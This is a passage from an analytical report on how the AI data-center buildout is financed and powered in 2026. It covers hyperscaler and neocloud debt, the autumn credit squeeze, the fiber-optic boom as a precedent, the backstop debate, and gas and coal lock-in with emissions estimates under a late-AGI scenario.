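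*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that advanced computing accounts for about 31 percent of this year's investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Dow Jones, 2026) gives the Bank of England's figure as about 8 percent, but that figure covers only the hyperscalers' bonds and compares them with a broader total.

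Much of the borrowing takes place outside the technology companies. A developer sets up a special-purpose company whose only asset is one data center. A hyperscaler signs a long lease, and banks lend to the special-purpose company because they trust the hyperscaler to pay rent. The loan does not appear as debt in the hyperscaler's accounts. In October 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a $27 billion venture to build a campus in Louisiana. Meta's first lease there lasts only four years, but Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, so it must compensate investors if it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount.

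Lichtenberg reports that seven companies, including Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia, have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and made more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay commitments. Their ordinary debt will exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). These totals add up many years of payments for which the companies will receive data centers and chips, so they are not estimates of losses.

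Neoclouds borrow in a riskier way. CoreWeave rents buildings and borrows to buy chips, using the chips and its customers' contracts as collateral. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times report that CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more on its data centers but rents out the computing for shorter periods. When a customer's contract ends, CoreWeave still owes rent on the building and has to find a new customer for older chips.

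Chip makers also help their customers pay for chips. They buy shares in AI companies and neoclouds, which spend some of the money on chips, and they guarantee to lenders that used chips will keep a certain value. The Fed calls this circular financing and warns that the guarantors may be more exposed to a downturn than their accounts show. These guarantees cost Nvidia nothing while chips are scarce, but if AGI is late and chip prices collapse, Nvidia will have to pay lenders just as its own sales are falling.

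### Where a two-year delay would cause the first default

If the AI revenue that companies expect in 2027 and 2028 arrives two years late, an unprofitable AI company such as OpenAI would probably be the first to break a contract. The first missed debt payment would more likely come from a neocloud or a developer that relies on that contract.

| Borrower | What repays the debt | Likely effect of a two-year delay |
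|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon | Profits from their other businesses | Lower profits, no default |
| Oracle | Profits from software, and increasingly rent from OpenAI | Loss of its investment-grade rating; default possible if OpenAI stops paying |
| Special-purpose company with a hyperscaler as tenant | Rent | None at first, then trouble when the loan falls due |
| Neocloud, or a developer with a neocloud as tenant | Customer contracts and new loans | First defaults |
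| Chip maker that has guaranteed used chips | Profits from new chips | Large payments to lenders |

CoreWeave's accounts show why neoclouds would get into trouble first if lenders pulled back. It paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter, 23 percent of its revenue, and lost $709 million. It plans capital spending of $37 to $39 billion this year, about three times its expected revenue. It therefore needs outside money every quarter to build the sites its customers have ordered. If lenders refuse, it can't deliver the sites or collect the revenue that was supposed to repay earlier loans.

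*Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a memo in which CoreWeave's chief executive says the company's backlog (revenue under signed contracts) "more than supports all of our debt obligations". The backlog has since grown from $104 billion in June to about $132.5 billion. Much of it comes from Microsoft and Meta, which could pay even if AGI were late. But CoreWeave has to buy chips and rent buildings to earn that money, so only part of the $132.5 billion is available to repay lenders.

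A developer can default even if its tenant pays every month. 董's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！* reports that some special-purpose companies have paired short bank loans with leases of 15 to 19 years, so they have to refinance between 2028 and 2032. A developer with a $10 billion loan at 7 percent would owe $700 million a year in interest, which $900 million in annual rent after expenses would cover. If the loan fell due in 2029 and lenders then wanted 10 percent, the interest would rise to $1 billion, more than the rent. Lenders who had just learned that AGI was late might well ask for 10 percent, or might not lend at all.

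### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Lenders showed this on a small scale in September and October. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026), citing unnamed foreign media, reports that AI-related borrowing worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. American companies sold no investment-grade AI bonds that month. The later figures below come from 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), which gives a slightly higher figure for June.

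| Month in 2026 | AI-related borrowing |
|---|---|
| June | $113–115 billion |
| August | More than $46 billion |
| September | $23 billion |
| October | About $53 billion |
| November (to the 29th) | $80 billion |

The October figure is the year's $599 billion minus the November figure and the $466 billion that 吳 gives for the first nine months, so it is right only if both articles' totals are counted the same way. For the year, Bloomberg counts $368 billion of bonds from cloud companies and data center developers, while the Fed counts more than $680 billion of advanced-computing debt. The Fed includes some privately sold securities and leaves out others, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). By any of these counts, borrowing was far higher than in 2025.

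Oracle was the first large company to come under pressure. In July, the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. About 20 banks had lent about $18 billion in 2025 for the Stargate campus in New Mexico, where Oracle is to be the tenant. When the banks tried to sell parts of the loan in September, dealers quoted it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 吳. The campus still needed the gas pipeline that the state had kept off public land.

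Oracle then sent the developer a force majeure notice, reserving the right to delay payments because of events outside Oracle's control. Peck (2026) reports in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 fell to 77 cents on the dollar. Some of that fall reflects higher interest rates, which lower the price of every long bond. The notice does not cancel the lease, and Oracle says the project is on schedule. The Information reported that Oracle owes rent even if the campus has no power, according to people familiar with the loan whom 董 cites in *银行撤退、债券折价*. If they are right, a power delay costs Oracle money but leaves the lenders fairly safe, as long as Oracle can pay.

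EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) relays a Reuters report that bonds CoreWeave had sold in June at a yield of 9.675 percent were yielding about 15 percent in mid-October. A chart of those yields spread on X, and on October 14 CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent and Oracle's fell 8.8 percent. The chart contained no news about CoreWeave's customers or data centers, so it is poor evidence that anything changed at the company that week.

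The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt also rose, to 11.17 percent of the insured amount per year, according to 董's *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*. If lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a seller of that insurance breaks even when the chance of default is 11.17 ÷ 0.6, or about 18.6 percent a year. This implies a 64 percent chance of default over five years, close to the 63 percent that 董 reports. Investors' own estimate was probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking on risk.

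Borrowing recovered in November and was higher than in any other month except June. Investment-grade companies did most of the borrowing. CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast but ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). The debt market has therefore reopened mainly for the companies that a late AGI would hurt least.

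### What investors were worried about

Investors might have pulled back because they doubted either that customers would pay for all this computing or that the sites would get power on time. The prices of risky data center bonds help to distinguish these explanations. 董 reports Morgan Stanley's figures for 20 such bonds, each financing sites for a single tenant. The table gives the extra yield investors wanted over government bonds in late September, before the worst of CoreWeave's troubles.

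| Bonds | Tenant | Final delivery | Extra yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bonds (average) | Fluidstack, with Google's backing | Varies | 1.95 points |
| Seven bonds (average) | CoreWeave | Varies | 4.0 points |
| Applied Digital, due 2030 | CoreWeave | October 2026 | 2.18 points |
| Galaxy | CoreWeave | March 2028 | 5.59 points |
| Zenith Arc | Jane Street | October 2028 | 5.99 points |

The yields suggest that investors cared about when a site would open as well as who would pay the rent. On average, they wanted twice as much extra yield when CoreWeave was paying the rent as when Google backed it. But the two individual CoreWeave bonds had very different yields. Investors treated the site that was about to open almost as favorably as those with Google's backing, and wanted 3.4 points more for the one that would not be finished until 2028. The bond for Jane Street's site, which also had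 a distant delivery date, had the highest yield in the table, even though Jane Street is a trading firm whose ability to pay does not depend on selling AI.

Other deals also suggest that the problem is construction. The Information reported that CleanSpark, which is building a data center for Meta, had to sell its bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar even though Meta has an excellent credit rating. All four risky data center bonds issued since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. Parekh adds that Microsoft withdrew from a British site whose developer does not expect grid power until the 2030s.

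A late delivery date worries investors because it leaves more time for something to go wrong with the power supply and for demand to weaken before the first rent arrives. An investor who expected AGI to come late would avoid the Galaxy bond and buy the Applied Digital one, but so would an investor worried about electrical transformers. The bond prices therefore suggest that investors probably don't doubt demand today, but investors could still doubt demand in 2028.

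A simpler explanation is that companies tried to borrow too much at once. In about one week in early October, SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle were seeking more than $150 billion, mostly for chips, while some US Treasury yields were near their highest since 2002. A portfolio manager at RBC said the problem was absorbing the supply. The recovery in November supports this explanation better than the other two. Monthly borrowing more than tripled in eight weeks, which is too short a time for demand for AI or the wait for a grid connection to have changed much.

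Each explanation probably applies to some borrowers, and all three applied to Oracle's loan. None depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Investors have reacted to delays of months at a few sites, but not yet to a delay of years in a whole industry's revenue. Brill (2026), who manages investment-grade bonds at Invesco, says in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine how fast AI develops. If so, another scare like September's could come before anyone knows whether AGI is late.

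### The fiber-optic boom of 1996 to 2001

The closest precedent is the telecommunications boom that followed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened American phone markets to new competitors. Over the next five years, telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. That is somewhat under $1 trillion in today's money, while the largest technology companies are expected to spend $745 billion in 2026 alone. Estimates of investment as a share of GDP vary. Parekh's chart shows 1.1 percent at the telecom peak and 3.6 percent now. Epoch AI's figure for early 2026 was 1.4 percent, and the Fed says only that the AI buildout may soon move faster than the telecom one.

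Telecom companies relied on a claim by the network operator WorldCom that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman showed that traffic was roughly doubling every year, so a three-year forecast based on WorldCom's rate was too high by a factor of about 250. Today's lenders have better information, because Anthropic's ninefold revenue growth appears in a securities filing. But they can still overestimate demand, as the telecom companies did, if they assume that such growth will continue.

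By common estimates, companies were using less than 5 percent of the new fiber in 2001 and about 15 percent four years later. These figures somewhat overstate the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the glass, so it makes sense to lay many spare strands at once. Engineers had also learned to send dozens of colors of light through one strand, so each could carry far more traffic than its owner had planned for. The price of long-distance capacity fell by around 90 percent on some routes.

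Global Crossing, which had laid cables under several oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, then bought a majority of it for $250 million. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history up to that time. Equipment makers had lent money to their own customers, much as Nvidia now supports its buyers. Lucent had committed about $8 billion to such loans and lost much of what it lent.

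People who had not paid for the cables got most of the benefit. Google bought unused fiber cheaply in the mid-2000s, and YouTube and Netflix later built businesses that needed inexpensive capacity. Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011, nine years after Global Crossing's bankruptcy, for about $3 billion including debt.

AI chips would be obsolete after nine years without a buyer. Fiber laid in 2000 still works, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the lasers and receivers at each end, but an old AI chip can only be replaced. If a new generation comes out every two years and does four times as much work per watt as the last, chips from 2028 will do one sixty-fourth as much work per watt as chips from 2034. Someone who bought a failed AI campus in 2034 would therefore be paying for the building, the cooling and the power supply, which make up about $14 billion of every $44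 billion that a campus costs today.

The fiber comparison makes AI spending look slightly worse than it is, because telecom companies also spent heavily on switches and other electronics that soon went out of date. AI companies are also using nearly everything they have built so far, which the fiber companies never did. But if AGI comes late and the industry fails, its successors will inherit a smaller share of the investment than Google and Netflix inherited from the fiber boom.

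### How losses could spread

The Fed finds that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, related lending funds and utilities. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold most of the riskiest debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this can make a panic worse, because investors do not know who will bear the losses and may sell everything connected with AI.

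A downgrade can spread financial trouble even without a default. Deutsche Bank warned that many funds would have to sell Oracle's bonds if the company lost its investment-grade rating, and Oracle is now one step from losing it. Losses could also spread if CoreWeave missed rent payments, because it is the only or main tenant behind $14.1 billion of the $45.6 billion of bonds in Morgan Stanley's count. The developers Applied Digital, Core Scientific and Galaxy all need CoreWeave's payments to repay their own lenders. The brokerage Citadel Securities has warned that even the technology giants could be affected through the projects they guarantee, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026).

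The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI's financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one market has become more likely to spread to others, though spillovers have been limited so far. The autumn squeeze fits this description, since a fall in CoreWeave's bonds lowered the prices of other AI borrowers' bonds, but no large deal collapsed and lending recovered within two months.

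In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that the AI boom might end in a bust like the dot-com one but was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, because companies were not financing it with debt. That reason is much weaker now, since companies borrowed more than two and a half times as much for AI in the first eleven months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

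The Fed estimates that $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing is outstanding, compared with about $1.3 trillion of American subprime mortgages in early 2007. Losses like those on subprime mortgages are unlikely, because the economy is much larger now and companies with other sources of profit owe most of the AI debt. However, the Fed's figure excludes private loans, and their total is hard to measure.

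Falling share prices could do more damage than defaults. Gita Gopinath, who had recently left the IMF's second-highest post, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion. Households would then spend less, and the economy would lose the data center construction that has supported its growth. The Fed's staff have started to model an "AI disappointment" as one of their scenarios. A delay in AGI would do less harm if investors came to expect it gradually.

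### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025 people argued over whether the government should share any such losses. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for support from banks, private investors and perhaps the government. She mentioned a federal "backstop", or guarantee, which would lower the cost of loans and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of the price of its chips.

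Within hours Friar wrote that the word "backstop" had confused her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He said the United States had at least five leading AI companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories and did not want them for its data centers.

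OpenAI had not kept to that line in its requests. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* requested loan guarantees for buying American-made chips. Those guarantees are much closer to what Friar described than a guarantee for a factory would be. Supporting factories is defensible because they take years to build and can serve many customers, but that argument does not extend to one company's chip purchases.

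A government loan guarantee would move much of the cost of a late AGI from lenders to taxpayers. Suppose the government guarantees a $27 billion loan for $30 billion of chips, enough for one gigawatt, with a working life of four years. If the borrower fails after two years without having repaid any of the loan, the chips are worth at most $15 billion and taxpayers owe at least $12 billion. Lenders would also have less reason to ask whether the borrower could survive a delay.

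Sacks's argument is convincing if one company fails because it made worse decisions than its rivals. But if AGI is late, all five would miss their planned revenue at about the same time, and there might be no healthy rival to take over the contracts. A government that had refused to guarantee any single company would then also face requests from banks, insurers and utilities, and those would be harder to turn down.

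## Lock-in of gas and coal generation

A gas plant built to power an AI company's data center could keep running after the company goes bankrupt. A new owner could buy the plant cheaply and run it for decades, so building for early AGI could lead to lasting emissions as well as debts if AGI comes late.

### What counts as lock-in

*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) explains why industrial economies keep burning fossil fuels even when cleaner technology would cost no more. As an energy system grows, its equipment gets cheaper, its engineers get more skilled, and companies and government agencies come to depend on it. Unruh calls the result "carbon lock-in" and describes it as persistent but not permanent.

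Researchers measure the physical part of lock-in as committed emissions, the carbon dioxide (CO2) that existing equipment will release if it runs for its expected life. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reports an estimate that the world's existing power plants would emit another 307 billion tonnes if each ran for 40 years. The estimate is 98 billion tonnes if they run for 20 years and 578 billion if they run for 60.

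Yearly emissions can fall while committed emissions barely change. Eos' *Committed U.S. Power Emissions Incompatible with Paris Agreement* describes a 2020 analysis of the American shift from coal to gas. Annual emissions dropped much more than committed emissions because the new gas plants had most of their operating lives left.

Some of the fossil plants running during the AI boom would have run without it. S&P Global (2025) reports that dozens of coal plants have delayed closing to meet electricity demand, but Colorado let one of them, Comanche 2, run an extra year because the unit next to it had broken down. A gas plant beside a new data center in Texas exists only because of the data center. While it serves that data center, its emissions are part of the emissions from running AI. They become lock-in once a company building from scratch would choose something cleaner, and the owner runs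 the gas plant only because it is already there.

### Why haste favors gas

Leaving the chips in a one-gigawatt data center idle for a month costs about as much as two and a half years of gas to power it. The chips lose about $500 million in value a month. A combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine, needs about 6.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour. If gas costs $4 per million Btu, running a one-gigawatt plant at 85 percent of capacity takes about $194 million of fuel a year.

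Developers also have little reason to wait for an efficient plant. A simple-cycle turbine, which does not recover its waste heat, burns about 50% more gas than an efficient plant. The extra fuel costs around $100 million a year, as much as leaving the chips idle for six days.

The alternatives to on-site gas are slow. Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading* puts the usual wait for a grid connection at seven years. Crews can install gas turbines within weeks of delivery, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026). Bank of America expects data center demand to exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030, according to *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026). Its analysts think developers will fill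 the gap with on-site gas and batteries.

All of this assumes that customers would use the chips. If AGI is late and customers need only half of a new site's capacity, a few months' delay costs the owner much less, and it becomes easier to justify a cleaner power source that takes longer to come online.

### Aschenbrenner's 1,200 wells

Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for gas in *Situational Awareness*. He calculated that the Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to run 250 GW of combined-cycle plants. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells. Forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could finish them in ten months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion and take around two years to build.

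His well count is slightly low by his own figures. At combined-cycle efficiency, 100 GW takes 14.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day. He assumes 0.01 billion cubic feet a day from each new well, so the cluster would need 1,440 wells and a year of drilling. His estimate for replacing exhausted wells, two a month with a single rig, is further off and would be right for a 10 GW cluster. He gives each well a lifetime output of 20 billion cubic feet, so a 100 GW cluster would use up 22 wells a month and keep about seven rigs busy. The United States could still supply the gas, since the Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019.

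The plants have become more expensive. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) uses $2,000 per kilowatt for a combined-cycle plant, twice Aschenbrenner's figure. At that price, 100 GW of plants would cost $200 billion, still less than 5 percent of the $4.4 trillion that a 100 GW cluster would cost at today's prices. In addition to the two-year construction time, buyers now face a wait for turbines that can last into the 2030s.

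Aschenbrenner would have preferred clean energy, but he put national security ahead of climate commitments, including those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He argued that the country should accept more emissions in order to build AGI before its rivals. If AGI comes in 2045, plants that opened in 2028 will have run for 17 years before the country benefits from that trade. His second choice, loosening the rules that slow down solar, batteries, small reactors and geothermal plants, is the better plan for someone who expects AGI in the 2040s.

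### New gas and clean power by late 2026

Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, counts far more planned gas plants than it did at the start of the year. For January, *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world* (Martos, 2026) gives the total, Power 107 gives the data center figure, and Particle News' *Data Centers Drive US Gas Power Boom* gives the construction figure.

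| US gas-fired capacity | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In development | 252 GW | 378 GW |
| In development to power data centers directly | 97 GW | 189 GW |
| Under construction | About 30 GW | 52 GW |

Only 16.9 GW of the capacity under construction is for data centers. More than half of the proposed data center projects have not named a supplier for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Martos told Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) that it was almost impossible to guess which proposals were serious. In Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*, Cleanview's founder estimates that about 30 percent of proposed American gas plants have historically opened. At that rate, about 57 GW of the 189 GW would open. Rives and Dlin (2026) found that plans for new fossil plants slowed in the second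 quarter, although Global Energy Monitor's count rose sharply over the half year.

Many of these plants would be inefficient engines and simple turbines, which make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for data centers because developers can get them sooner. Xie and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply 20 percent of the electricity for American AI data centers in 2030, with simple-cycle turbines providing 83 percent of that. In Texas, a cleaner grid would cut AI emissions in 2030 from 17 million to 10 million tonnes, but on-site gas would bring them back up to 16 million.

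Clean power still makes up most of what American developers plan to connect to the grid. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, find about 285 GW of all kinds planned or under construction, mainly solar, wind and batteries. This is less than Martos's total for gas alone because they count only projects developers have reported to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. The planned gas plants would still produce about as much electricity as the planned solar and wind farms, because they can run for more hours. Developers cancelled 4.7 percent of planned clean capacity in 2025, compared with 2.9 percent of planned fossil capacity. Congress had shortened the tax credits for wind and solar.

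The EIA expects clean sources to meet most of the growth in power demand in the near term. Its *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports plans to add 86 GW in 2026. *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables* (Walton, 2026) covers the agency's November forecast, which includes more than 26 GW of new batteries in 2027.

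Technology companies have signed nuclear contracts too. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor that its owner is restarting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The same year, Google ordered 500 MW of small reactors from Kairos Power for delivery by 2035. Meta agreed in 2025 to buy the output of an existing Illinois reactor, and in January 2026 it announced deals to support up to 6.6 GW of new and existing nuclear capacity by 2035. A contract with a running reactor adds no clean power unless the reactor would otherwise have closed. The new reactors will add clean power, but most will start running too late for AGI in 2028.

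### Coal plants kept open

American companies closed 2.6 GW of coal capacity in 2025, the least in 15 years, according to EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). They had planned to close 8.5 GW, but postponed 4.8 GW of those closures and cancelled another 1.1 GW. Taylor and Reolfi put 2025 retirements at less than 1 GW, possibly because they left out the Intermountain plant in Utah, whose 1.8 GW capacity is about the size of the gap.

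Federal emergency orders account for part of the delay in closing coal plants. The Department of Energy ordered coal units totaling 3.2 GW to stay available, according to the EIA. The department's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) credits the administration with saving more than 17 GW of coal capacity in 2025. That is at least twice what the EIA's figures support, unless it includes many plants that were due to close in later years.

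The US Energy Department has issued seven orders to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closure in May 2025. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that there was no real emergency, but the department asked for a rehearing and renewed the order in November (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*). Campbell's owner has spent more than $300 million to keep the plant running (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*). The department's latest order of this kind, for a unit in Orlando, runs until the end of February 2027.

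The department justifies these orders by the risk of blackouts, without mentioning AGI, and Campbell would probably be under orders whenever AI companies expected AGI. Georgia's Bowen coal plant is more closely connected to data centers. It may run until 2038 instead of 2035, partly to meet demand that comes largely from them, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). If Bowen runs at half its capacity of a little over 3 GW, the three extra years would add about 42 million tonnes of CO2, as much as a one-gigawatt gas plant emits in 15 years.

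The decision about Bowen is easier to reverse than a decision to build a gas plant. If it becomes clear by 2033 that AGI is far off and data centers need less power, Georgia Power can still close Bowen in 2035. A gas plant that opens in 2028 will have most of its life ahead of it in 2033, and its owner will want to earn back the cost.

Nationally, coal's recovery may already be over. Emissions from American power plants rose 4 percent in 2025, partly because of coal (Lutz 2026, *CO2 emissions from US power sector rose 4% last year*). But in its November forecast, the EIA expects power plants to burn less coal and renewables to meet most of the growth in demand.

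### What the gas plants would emit

A one-gigawatt plant that runs at 85 percent of capacity produces about 7.4 million megawatt-hours a year:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.85 = 7.4 million MWh

A combined-cycle plant emits 0.35 to 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. For each gigawatt of capacity, that is 2.6 to 3 million tonnes a year, or 78 to 90 million tonnes over 30 years. Seto and colleagues cite a similar figure of one billion tonnes for every 12 GW of new gas plants, or 83 million tonnes per gigawatt.

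| Gas plants for US data centers | Capacity | CO2 per year | CO2 over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 16.9 GW | 44–51 million tonnes | 1.3–1.5 billion tonnes |
| 30 percent of those in development | 57 GW | 148–171 million tonnes | 4.4–5.1 billion tonnes |
| All in development | 189 GW | 491–567 million tonnes | 15–17 billion tonnes |

American power plants emit about 1.5 billion tonnes a year, so the plants in the middle row would add roughly a tenth to that if no other plants closed. The bottom row is an extreme case, because most of those plants will probably never open.

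Real plants could emit more or less than this. A simple-cycle turbine running as many hours would emit about 3.9 million tonnes per gigawatt a year. But developers install spare units at isolated sites, so the average unit there will run well below 85 percent. According to Particle News, Global Energy Monitor estimates that the 252 GW in development in January would emit 12.1 billion tonnes over its lifetime. This is 48 million tonnes per gigawatt, a little over half the figure used here.

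Xie and colleagues' forecast is also lower. They expect AI data centers worldwide to emit 68.7 million tonnes in 2030, up from 20.4 million in 2024. They count only sites they could document, which total 48.5 GW. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the world to have more than 200 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2028. If he is right, Xie and colleagues' forecast is much too low.

These figures leave out methane, the main component of natural gas, which escapes from wells and pipelines. Estimates of American leakage range from about 1 to 3 percent of production. If 2 percent escapes, the warming effect over 100 years is about 22 percent larger than from the CO2 alone. Over 20 years it is about 60 percent larger, because methane traps much more heat than CO2 but breaks down in about a decade. With 2 percent leakage, the 57 GW in the table would have the same 100-year effect as 5.4 to 6.2 billion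 tonnes of CO2.

### If the data centers no longer need the power

If AGI comes late, most of these gas plants would probably keep running and emitting to serve ordinary AI, because owners of finished data centers lose less by renting out chips at low prices than by switching them off. Emissions would fall only where a data center closed or cut its power use sharply, and even then that would depend on how the plant was used afterward.

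The table shows the possibilities for a one-gigawatt combined-cycle plant that loses its data center.

| What the plant does | Its own CO2 per year | Change in total emissions from losing no other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Closes, or stands idle without a grid connection | None | None |
| Runs 5 percent of the time as backup | 0.2 million tonnes | Up to 0.2 million tonnes more |
| Runs half the time for new customers | 1.6 million tonnes | 1.6 million tonnes more |
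| Runs half the time in place of wind and solar | 1.6 million tonnes | 1.6 million tonnes more |
| Runs half the time in place of coal | 1.6 million tonnes | 2.7 million tonnes less |

A plant with no grid connection is the most likely to be stranded and the least likely to cause lock-in, because it cannot sell power to anyone else if its data center no longer needs it. A grid-connected plant can keep running by selling to other customers. If a utility is already recovering the construction cost from its customers, the plant is worth operating as long as it covers its running costs. Pipeline owners also have a reason to want gas plants kept open, because their pipelines are worth little without them.

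Seto and colleagues explain that such a plant can outlast cheaper competitors because its owner compares the full cost of building and running a clean replacement mainly with the cost of fuel for the old plant. When gas costs $4 per million Btu, fuel for a combined-cycle plant costs $26 per megawatt-hour. If new solar power with batteries costs $50 per megawatt-hour, the owner keeps burning gas unless a carbon tax of about $70 a tonne closes the gap. For a simple-cycle turbine, which uses $40 of fuel per megawatt-hour, a tax of about $19 a tonne would be enough. The inefficient turbines that developers are buying in a hurry emit more per unit of electricity, but they would be the first to close.

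Surplus gas plants reduced emissions after the building boom of the early 2000s, because cheap fuel let them replace coal generation. A new surplus could do the same, but there is less coal generation left to replace, and federal orders are keeping coal plants open. The Environmental Protection Agency has also repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, which would have made old plants more expensive to run.

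*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) points out that congested lines or a shortage of storage can keep emissions high in one area even when the region adds more renewable power than it needs. A surplus gas plant there would keep running for longer. Xie and colleagues suggest that data centers could switch to the grid and keep their turbines as backup where grid connections arrive on time.

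### Whether AGI would repay the emissions

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway. He would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. If AGI will make clean energy much cheaper, the harm from burning gas for a few extra years seems small by comparison.

To see how much AGI's arrival date matters, suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2028 and, without AGI, would cut emissions by an equal amount each year, to zero by 2078. Suppose also that AGI halves the time left to reach zero when it arrives, and that each trillion tonnes of CO2 causes 0.45°C of warming.

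| AGI arrives | CO2 avoided | Warming avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 500 billion tonnes | 0.23°C |
| 2035 | 370 billion tonnes | 0.17°C |
| 2045 | 218 billion tonnes | 0.10°C |
| 2050 | 157 billion tonnes | 0.07°C |

Judged by size alone, Schmidt's argument holds even if AGI is long delayed. Arrival in 2045 instead of 2028 loses 56 percent of the benefit, but the rest is still far larger than the roughly 5 billion tonnes that 57 GW of gas plants would emit over 30 years.

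But the gas plants should be credited only for how much sooner AGI arrives because of them. In this example, to offset their emissions they would have to bring AGI forward by about three months if it comes around 2028, and by between four and five months if it comes around 2045. If there is only a 10 percent chance that AGI would speed up the energy transition this much, they would have to bring it forward by about two and a half years in the 2028 case and almost four years in the 2045 case. They might do that if AGI is close and a power shortage is holding it back. This is much less plausible for AGI in 2045, since companies would have had 17 years to find cleaner power.

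The assumption that AGI would halve the remaining time is also doubtful. Unruh mainly argued that technologies that save both money and carbon already existed in 2000 but spread slowly. In 1980 the British government found that the country could use 20 percent less energy through measures that would pay for themselves. Ten years later, after the country had made those savings, the government found another 20 percent. If politics, permits and paid-for plants delay the transition, better inventions will speed it up only to a limited extent. An invention that made clean power cheaper than the fuel for an existing gas plant would overcome most of these obstacles, and AGI might produce one.

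Supporters of Schmidt's view can reply that AI is already cutting emissions. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists better forecasts of electricity demand, early detection of faulty equipment and help balancing wind and solar power. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by 1.4 billion tonnes, about 5 percent of the energy-related total, but warned that companies were not on course to adopt them that widely. That cut would be more than eight times the yearly emissions of the 57 GW of gas plants, and it would not depend on when AGI arrives. But a grid operator can forecast demand with a tiny fraction of the computing in a one-gigawatt data center, so these savings are a better argument for using today's AI than for building gas plants to reach AGI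 sooner.

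## How the buildout affects when and how suddenly AGI arrives

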